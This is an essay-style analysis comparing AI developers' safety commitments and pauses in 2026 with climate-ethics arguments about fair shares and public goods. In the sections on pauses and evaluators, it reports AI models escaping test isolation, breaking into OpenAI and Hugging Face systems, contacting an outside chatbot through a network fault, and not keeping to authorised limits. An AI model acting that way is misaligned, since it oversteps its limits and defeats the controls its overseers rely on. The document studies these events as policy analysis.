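Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the company's 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, issued on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. The two can differ greatly. For models that could replace the world's few leading specialists in developing new biological weapons, Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to show that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to misuse or steal the model. Anthropic itself promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now, apply them to more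 uses of the model, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

Anthropic has committed to some measures regardless of what its rivals do. It has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also planned ambitious research projects on security, and announced in April 2026 that it had launched them.

Three further commitments depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or that help double the pace of AI progress.

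- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models if necessary.
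- If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

If Anthropic were six months ahead of its nearest competitor and needed nine months to make a model safe, its promise to delay would expire before it finished the work.

None of these commitments covers a careless competitor that is level with Anthropic or close behind. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases outside the list. If it goes ahead largely because others already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must both approve the risk report. In that report, Anthropic must compare its models and precautions with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and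 encourage regulation.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy is that the risk depends on every developer. If one pauses while others go on without strong precautions, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The company says this has not yet happened but considers it likely. It therefore made the change because it expected others to neglect safety, and it names no company that has done so. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

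*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports a second reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could force it to take expensive precautions or even pause. That is a good reason to change who decides that a model is dangerous, or on what evidence, but it does not explain why restraint should depend on rivals.

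In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The critic argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on similar promises from others, it could have written that. The main commitment did not depend on what others promised, as the critic said. But in a footnote to the 2025 policy, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. The old policy was therefore not fully unconditional, and in this respect it resembled OpenAI's clause.

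### What happens when little is known about rivals

The two companies' policies differ most when a developer cannot tell how careful its rivals are. OpenAI keeps its requirements unless it can confirm that a rival has neglected safety. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its competitors are careful. The table compares the two policies for a highly capable model.

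| What the developer knows | OpenAI, framework of 2025 | Anthropic, policy of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No rival will soon have a comparable model | Keeps its requirements | Delays until it can show that the risk is contained, while its lead lasts |
| All comparable rivals are careful | Keeps its requirements | Matches or exceeds their precautions and delays if necessary |
| A comparable rival is careless | May lower its requirements, under the conditions | Makes no promise to delay, but would strongly consider it |
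| Too little to tell | Keeps its requirements | Uses its best judgement |

Developers keep many of their precautions secret, so the last row probably describes the usual case. Anthropic expects that it will often not know which scenario applies. On paper, OpenAI's policy is therefore stricter in the situation both companies are most likely to face. OpenAI's policy resembles a climate pledge that a government may reduce once others have clearly defaulted, while Anthropic's resembles the conditional pledges made around Copenhagen. But both policies are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own.

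### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised something similar.

Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the part on evaluation as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. NDTV Profit reported at the time that the accord was voluntary and legally unenforceable.

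Anthropic began to carry out its commitment on 15 October, when it gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers had worried that AI companies could control supposedly independent reviews by limiting what reviewers could see and publish. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how a model is built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

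METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access so far. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of inspectors placed in large banks by regulators. This comparison overstates METR's authority, because bank inspectors have a regulator's legal powers, while METR is there by invitation.

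ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI signed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated trial and feedback. The evaluators can get access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

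OpenAI calls this a first phase and expects longer "embedded engagements" later. So by December 2026 it had begun to keep its promise, but had not clearly matched what Anthropic gives METR. OpenAI also said the agreements support its commitments under the accord, so it was not acting only in response to Anthropic.

### Pauses and delays

In July 2026 OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during a test of their hacking abilities. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the existing controls failed to keep the models within the intended limits.

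On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI denied that the new safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach specifically. It had also found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing.

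A second pause followed a smaller escape. On 20 September a model in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the task took two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

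Reuters reported in late September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's safety page now lists two other models in the series, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, so the company did not hold back the whole generation.

Anthropic decided to delay the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

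Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary, according to a September report by ETV Bharat. The report said he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. His position is compatible with taking precautions, so it is not evidence that Meta neglects safety.

### Less, a fair share or more

To say that a developer is taking up the slack, we need to know what its fair share is and whether it is responding to others' neglect. Nobody has set fair shares for AI developers, so we can only compare a company's conduct with its own earlier promises and with the few commitments several companies have made together.

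OpenAI's pauses do not look like taking up the slack, because it stopped to repair faults in its own systems, and its framework already required a halt at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI points out that it put itself at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. This shows that it did not wait for its rivals, but a developer can act before others and still do no more than its share.

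Anthropic's delay is more likely to count as doing more than its fair share, because Anthropic says no incident prompted it. But if every developer ought to be moving more slowly, the delay may have been part of that share.

It is also hard to say whether the promise that Anthropic dropped went beyond its own share. If no developer should train a model whose risks it cannot contain, the promise committed Anthropic only to its share, and the new policy allows it to do less. But if a developer's share never includes a pause that would let careless rivals take the lead, the promise went beyond that share.

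| Case | Position in December 2026 | Less, a fair share or more |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | Framework under revision; OpenAI tightened its precautions in 2026 | Permits it to do less than its own standard requires |
| Anthropic's change of policy | In force since February | Allows less than it had promised; unclear whether less than its share |
| Anthropic's access for METR | Under way since October | More than the accord's general pledge; unclear whether more than its share |
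| OpenAI's four evaluators | Agreements signed, first phase | What the accord asks for, if OpenAI follows through |
| OpenAI's pauses | Finished | At most its share |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release shelved | At most its share |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Announced | Possibly more |
| Meta's view of a slowdown | A stated opinion, alongside one delayed model | Unclear |

California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its evaluators. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that about 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development above safety. If the allegations are true, OpenAI was doing less than its share in some respects while going further than most of the accord's wording required in others.

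In a post on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before its models passed each limit. They cited the cost of the September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a company be careful without falling behind its rivals. A developer's fair share would then be a required level of safety, whereas a state's is part of a total cut in emissions.

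OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits, so a developer that ignored them might face no penalty.

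## Which of the climate conclusions hold for AI developers

One state can make the emission cuts that another neglects because warming depends on total emissions. It is less clear whether a careful AI developer can make up for a careless one. If a developer's fair share is to bring its own models to a certain level of safety, exceeding that level does not make a rival's models safer. Which of the climate conclusions hold for developers therefore depends on how their efforts combine.

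### How efforts combine

Economists have traditionally assumed that public goods, which people can enjoy whether or not they helped to provide them, are additive, meaning that the amount provided is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. The amount of a weakest-link good is the smallest contribution anyone makes. If each landowner builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast, the wall protects the land behind it only up to the height of its lowest section. The amount of a best-shot good is the largest contribution. If several laboratories look for a vaccine, everyone can use the best one they find.

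Suppose three AI developers, P, Q and R, make safety efforts of 2, 8 and 7. Q responds to P's carelessness by raising its own effort to 10.

| How efforts combine | Level before | Level after Q's extra effort |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (the sum) | 17 | 19 |
| Best-shot (the largest) | 8 | 10 |
| Weakest-link (the smallest) | 2 | 2 |

Apart from leakage, emission cuts add up, so B's extra 25 units reduce warming whatever A does. If safety were a weakest-link good, Q could raise its effort to 100 and safety would stay at 2, the level of P's effort. But if Q used its two extra units to help P go from 2 to 4, safety would double. *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, a study of public goods with uncertain thresholds, explains that contributions to such goods are complements, so one person's effort cannot replace another's.

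The temptation to leave the work to others also depends on the type of good. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free riding to be lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. With a best-shot good, people can wait for somebody else to succeed, but anyone who shirks on a weakest-link good lowers the level for themselves too. That loss deters shirking only if the shirker values the good, so if P doesn't care about safety, it loses nothing it wants by staying at 2.

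The economist Scott Barrett adds goods of mutual restraint, which exist only while countries refrain from doing something, such as using nuclear weapons. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, applied his classification to a future in which governments develop superintelligent AI. It classed solving the technical problem of making such a system safe as a best-shot good, and expected that at least one government would probably try to provide it if there were no race. It classed refraining from seizing the benefits for one's own country as mutual restraint. In Barrett's scheme, agreements on mutual restraint are hard to enforce, while those on best-shot goods normally are not.

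### Which safety goods a careful developer can supply alone

We use "safety good" to mean anything a developer supplies to lower the risk from AI, such as research, tools, testing, safeguards or restraint. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI safety includes all three of Hirshleifer's types. Breakthroughs in making systems robust could be best-shot goods. Basic safety measures and monitoring could be weakest-link goods, because unsafe development anywhere may endanger everyone. The paper treats the joint development of assessment standards as an additive good. The table extends this idea to what developers do.

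| Safety good | How efforts mostly combine | What Q's extra effort achieves |
|---|---|---|
| A published method for making models safer | Best-shot | Helps every developer that adopts it |
| Searching for unknown dangers and publishing them | Additive | Finds more of them |
| Preventing accidents with one's own models | Partly additive | Lowers Q's part of the risk |
| Refusing to help people make weapons | Weakest-link | Little, if P's model gives the same help |
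| Not building a system that nobody can control | Mutual restraint | Little, if P builds one anyway |

A published method is a best-shot good only if careless developers use it. P will probably adopt a method that makes its models cheaper to run, and ignore one that delays each release by two months. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues mention interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which could improve oversight but also lead to riskier applications. If Q publishes such work, P may be able to build a more dangerous model faster. Testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content are easier to separate from capability, so they are better candidates for sharing.

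The weakest-link comparison can also make a careful developer's efforts look more futile than they are. Suppose the yearly chance of a disastrous accident is 10 per cent at P, 2 per cent at Q and 3 per cent at R, and the three chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster in a given year is then 14.4 per cent. Q can lower that to 13.6 per cent by halving its own risk, although P would lower it much further, to 9.7 per cent, by doing the same.

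### From states to companies

The climate conclusions are mostly about states. In *Climate Justice Beyond the State*, Umbers and Moss ask what states' failures imply for the corporations, cities and individuals within them. They argue that corporations have a duty to cut their emissions immediately, aggressively and unilaterally. If they are right, a company can't excuse its emissions by saying its government doesn't regulate them or its competitors emit as much.

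An AI developer controls its own products much as a manufacturer controls its own factories, so the argument that a manufacturer must cut its own emissions without waiting for others should apply to the developer too. But that argument only supports a duty to do one's own share. Another argument is needed to show that a company must also do what its competitors neglect.

That argument is harder to make for companies because they lack a state's authority. B can tax everyone in its territory, pass laws that bind all its industries, and spread the cost of extra cuts over millions of people, while Q can decide only what it builds, sells, publishes and pays for. Duties that require only control over one's own conduct therefore apply easily to companies, but a duty to make others comply becomes a duty to press for their compliance.

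An AI developer may be more like an oil company than a state. Both companies sell something that others use and that may harm third parties, and when either sells less, its competitors may sell more. *Climate justice and non-state actors* (Moss and Umbers, 2020) includes a chapter by Moss on the responsibility of the "carbon majors", the largest fossil fuel producers.

### A rival's neglect as an excuse

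A state must still make its own share of emission cuts when other states neglect theirs, because its excess emissions harm people regardless of who else is emitting. Much of the risk from AI is similar. If one developer's model escapes its operators' control and disables a hospital's computers, the patients are harmed even if another developer's models are more dangerous.

The premise fails where one harm duplicates another. If P's model already gives anyone free instructions for a certain attack, Q's refusal to give them protects nobody. Carbon dioxide is different because a second tonne does about as much damage as the first.

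OpenAI's clause on rivals relies on this kind of reasoning. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) objects that the framework treats competition as a reason to tolerate more danger rather than less. A rival's neglect can call for more care, as it did in the bridge example, where one driver's overloaded lorry obliged the other driver to wait. Similarly, if security teams can deal with only so many attacks at once and P's model already keeps them busy, attacks that Q's model adds will do more damage than they would alone. Q may relax a safeguard only if the harm it prevents would duplicate the harm from P's model, and should tighten it if the harm would add to P's.

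A developer could also argue that strict safeguards drive its customers to a more dangerous product. This is the counterpart of carbon leakage, and it can exceed 100 per cent, in which case the safeguards increase total harm. Suppose developer P's model causes 10 serious incidents a year for every million users, and developer Q's causes 2. Q has a million users. If Q weakens its safeguards, it keeps all its users but causes 4 incidents a year. If it keeps its safeguards and a tenth of its users move to P, there are 1.8 incidents among those who stay and 1 among those who leave, for a total of 2.8. With these figures, weakening the safeguards does less harm only if keeping them would drive more than a quarter of Q's users to P.

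So the argument is sound in principle, but it depends on how many customers would leave and how much worse the rival's product is. A developer that relies on it should have evidence for both. Every other developer can also make the same argument. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses an imaginary company that might justify mistreating a digital copy of a human mind by appealing to competition, and points out that if every company reasons this way, they create the competition they fear.

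Nobody has agreed on a total or on shares, so Q cannot say precisely what it owes. But Shue did not need exact shares to argue that some emissions were clearly excessive, and some conduct by developers may be clearly inadequate too. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding its models responsibly at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means making models pursue the aims their developers intend.) By that standard, a developer that continued at full speed would soon be doing less than its share, whatever its rivals did.

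The first climate conclusion therefore holds for developers, with a narrow exception. If P has made one of Q's precautions useless, Q may drop it. But Q still owes people protection, so it should put the effort it saves into a precaution that works.

### Unfairness and the risk of ruin

In the climate debate, the unfairness of extra work did not by itself remove a willing state's duty to do it, because the victims had a stronger complaint than the state did. That comparison applies equally to AI developers. If Q could prevent a serious attack by paying for tools that P should have developed, the potential victims have more at stake than Q does.

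The reasoning also holds only if the extra effort would protect somebody, which it often would not for a weakest-link good. If people can get help with a weapon from P's model, Q has no duty to make its own refusals ever stricter. The reason is that the extra strictness would achieve nothing, not that it would be unfair. The duty to take up the slack mainly applies to additive and best-shot goods, such as testing, research and tools that others can use.

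Developers also have reason to neglect these goods. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that AI safety may be underfunded by default because it is a public good. Blomquist and colleagues explain that a company pays for safety measures itself but cannot capture all the benefits. If Harrison and Hirshleifer's results apply to developers, free riding will be worst on best-shot goods, which a willing developer can most easily supply alone. Q should therefore expect to do more than its fair share of the work on them.

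A company may answer that, unlike a state, it can fail. If B spends too much on emission cuts, its people become poorer, but B still exists and can cut emissions next year. If Q spends too much on research that its rivals use for free, it may run out of money or lose its best staff, and then supply nothing. Suppose Q could afford to spend a tenth of its yearly research budget on shared safety tools for ten years, or could spend four-tenths for one year and then collapse. The first option provides two and a half times as much funding for the tools.

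This is a good reason to limit the extra work, but not to do less than one's share. A restaurant that can't afford to keep its kitchen clean should close, and so should Q if it cannot make a dangerous model safe enough and stay in business. Q's survival also matters less in itself than the basic needs that limit what a state must give up. Employees and investors would lose money if Q closed, but most could find other work or other investments.

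So unfairness matters no more among developers than among states. But a developer's limit is harder to set, because it depends partly on how much good the company would do if it survived, and the company is a poor judge of that.

### Who should do the extra work

Caney assigns extra climate work to those who have more than their just share and those with the most power to make a difference. Wealth is a fair guide to which states can cut more, but for developers it matters less than having the most capable models, the people who understand them and enough computing power to study them. A wealthy company without such models could pay for research on them but might be unable to do it itself.

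The few AI companies best able to do the extra work are also among those that contribute most to the danger. We can therefore assign the work to them without first deciding whether it should go to the most able or the most responsible, which can be different states in the climate case.

The principles do lead to different conclusions for companies that supply chips and data centres. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents assigned primary responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They assigned comparatively little to infrastructure providers, although AI development depends on their computing power. If responsibility depends on ability, these providers should bear more of it, since they could lend computing power to safety researchers at a modest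 cost without changing any model.

Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good may blur the responsibility of the leading developers. If everyone must contribute, each leading developer can present its own duty as a small part of a common task. We can avoid this if each developer remains fully responsible for the safety of its own models and only the work beyond that counts as a common task.

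Giving all the extra work to the most careful developer can also be a mistake. If Q is ahead of P and does all the shared research, it may lose its lead, and P may then determine the pace of development. A best-shot good only has to be produced well once, so Q could do the research while R and the infrastructure providers pay for part of it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes that many countries contribute to an international Safety Project with exceptional computing power, engineers and access to models. Such a project would be fairer than relying on Q and would continue if Q went bankrupt.

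So those best able to do the extra work should still do it, but they need not bear its full cost. Until others agree to pay, Q has the same complaint against them as B has against A, but this doesn't excuse Q from the work any more than it excuses B.

### Changing what rivals have reason to do

Caney prioritizes making clean energy cheap, which would lead even selfish states to cut emissions. Where AI safety is a weakest-link good, meaning that the least careful developer determines how safe everyone is, changing rivals' incentives matters even more, because nothing else improves safety.

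One way to do this is to make precautions cheaper. If a test would cost P $50 million to develop but save it only $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers, P will not develop it. But if Q publishes the test and P can run it for $10 million, P gains $10 million by using it, even if P cares nothing for the public. Q could also persuade large customers to buy only from developers that pass the test.

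*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that competition does not always reduce safety, and that incentives, legal liability and coordination can change the outcome. But experiments suggest that larger penalties alone may not be enough. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

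The more often participants chose to be unsafe, the higher their risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that participants would choose more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

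The experiment is weak evidence against relying on penalties alone, because its participants were not running companies and only the unsafe player could suffer the setback. A developer that releases a dangerous model puts other people at risk. Fines or liability are meant to make the developer take that harm into account, and the experiment did not test such rules.

A company's lack of authority matters most here. B can put a carbon price on A's exports, but Q can only ask a government to restrict P's products. If Q and R agree to hold products back, they may break competition law, whereas no such law stops states from making a treaty. Even a government may be unable to regulate P. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to countries with lighter rules, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that a race to the bottom is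 hard to regulate beyond the borders of a sovereign state.

Lawmakers have good reason to be suspicious when a leading company asks for regulation, because the company can propose rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Q can reduce this suspicion by supporting rules that would cost it more than they would cost its rivals, such as requirements that apply only to the most capable models.

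Caney's conclusion therefore applies more strongly to AI, but Q can act on only part of it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and ethics, found that papers on the AI race largely agree that competition undermines precautions. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation between developers and states credible and enforceable. If nobody can, Q can use only cheaper tools and persuasion.

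### Whether others follow

A state that cuts emissions first can lead others to follow by showing that cuts are cheap, by lowering the cost of technology or by meeting the condition another state attached to its pledge. The first two ways apply to AI developers with little change. If Q releases a model with strong safeguards and keeps its customers, P learns that safeguards need not ruin a company. As in Brandt's model, this is weaker evidence for P if Q has advantages that P lacks, such as customers who will pay more for a careful supplier.

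Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also offers some support. After their main predictions failed, they looked for other patterns and found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. For a participant who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe choice by the opponent as after a safe one. If developers behave similarly, each careful decision by Q makes P a little more likely to be careful next time.

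But Q falls behind by setting this example. If Q plays safe for five rounds and P does not, P gains a lead of 2.5 steps, and participants who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often. When both players had just played safe, participants with a lead made fewer unsafe choices, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. When a participant had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, as P has here, the estimates suggest that a lead did not reduce unsafe choices and may have slightly encouraged them. A careful developer that lets a careless one get ahead therefore can't count on the careless one to slow down.

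*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most kinds of intellectual work. It argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. If so, holding back should make them somewhat less likely to race. The size of this effect is unknown, and a rival determined to win may treat restraint as an opportunity.

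Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, has said that when a developer suspects its model could take over the world but isn't sure it would try, the decision to pause may depend on how others would react. A pause might convince governments and competitors that the danger is real, or they might laugh at the company and carry on. A commenter quotes Karnofsky's remarks in response to Carlsmith's (2025) essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, which discusses when Anthropic should leave the race.

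Some first steps are riskier for Q than others. Letting outside evaluators in or publishing a test takes little time, so Q can do it even if nobody follows. OpenAI made its promise on evaluators after Anthropic's, though perhaps not only because of it. Pausing for a year is much riskier. Q could reduce the risk by announcing that it will pause for as long as P and R do the same, and by saying how they could check. This would also meet the duty that Caney thinks everyone may have, to signal a willingness to cooperate.

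It is therefore plausible that developers who adopt cheap, visible measures first can get others to follow, but this is unproven for long pauses. Q's offer to pause if others do is not the kind of conditional pledge Shue criticised, provided that Q already does its share and the pause would go beyond it.

### Developers as a source of the danger

We have treated Q as a careful developer that makes up for a careless one, but a critic will say that Q is building dangerous systems too and that its first duty is to stop. A state in B's position also emits, but on Miller's view its remaining emissions are innocent once it has done its share. It is unclear whether a developer of the most advanced AI has an innocent share of risk. If nobody yet knows how to build these systems safely, the fair amount of risk for each developer to impose may be zero.

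Some people inside the companies accept much of this criticism. Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 even though he thinks the technology it and similar companies are building has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that the benefits do not currently justify any company, including Anthropic, in developing superintelligence. Others have left. Huamani (2026) reported in *Gambling with our lives* that a former Anthropic researcher had quit in alarm at what he saw in three years there.

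The usual defence is that if a careful company does not build the system, someone less responsible will. Katja Grace described this worry in Time and questioned the arms race comparison it depends on. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argued that trying to stop anyone from building a disastrous machine deserves at least as serious a hearing as trying to build a safe one first.

Some invented numbers can illustrate what the defence requires. Suppose that if Q stays out, P will build a superintelligent system with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If Q joins the race, it has an even chance of finishing first and preventing P's system, and its own system would carry a 10 per cent risk. The overall risk then falls to 15 per cent. But Q's entry may also make P hurry. If P's risk rises to 30 per cent as a result, the overall risk is 20 per cent, the same as if Q had stayed out.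 If Q has to hurry as well and its own risk rises to 15 per cent, its entry has made a catastrophe more likely.

Joining the race is therefore defensible on these grounds only if Q has a good chance of winning, would be much safer than P, and would not speed P up much. The last condition is the most doubtful for a leading company, because its rivals are largely responding to it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* holds that its imaginary company, as the technological front runner, has a special burden to avoid contributing to a dangerous race. A small developer far behind adds less pressure to the race but is also less likely to win.

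Even if the numbers favour Q, someone who thinks it is wrong to impose a grave risk on people without their consent will say that Q may not do so merely because P would impose a greater one. Shue made a similar objection to bargaining with wrongful emissions. A defender of Q could reply that the people at risk would presumably prefer a 15 per cent risk to a 20 per cent one. This reply is strong if the figures are reliable, but they come from Q's own staff, many of whom own shares in Q.

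Q also cannot offset its contribution to the danger by doing extra safety research. B can in principle cancel a tonne of its emissions by paying for a tonne of cuts abroad, because the two tonnes are equivalent. No common unit measures both an interpretability paper and the risk from a new model, so the paper cannot cancel part of that risk in the same way. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats restraint in building more capable systems as a separate factor from safety progress and risk evaluation. Safety research can shorten the time for which restraint is necessary, but it does not replace restraint in the meantime.

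The objection therefore changes the order of a developer's duties. Q must first stop adding to the danger where it can, for instance by not training a system whose risks it cannot contain. Only then should it provide extra tools and research for others. If Q's departure would leave development to P and raise the overall risk, Q has a reason to stay, but it should be able to show this to people who do not profit from its staying.

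Q could still help after leaving the race. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may at some point have reason to drop out on its own, and should then turn to advocacy or public alignment research. Such research is a best-shot good, so others could benefit from it even if Q sold nothing. But without new models of its own, Q would have to study older ones or persuade its former rivals to give it access to theirs.
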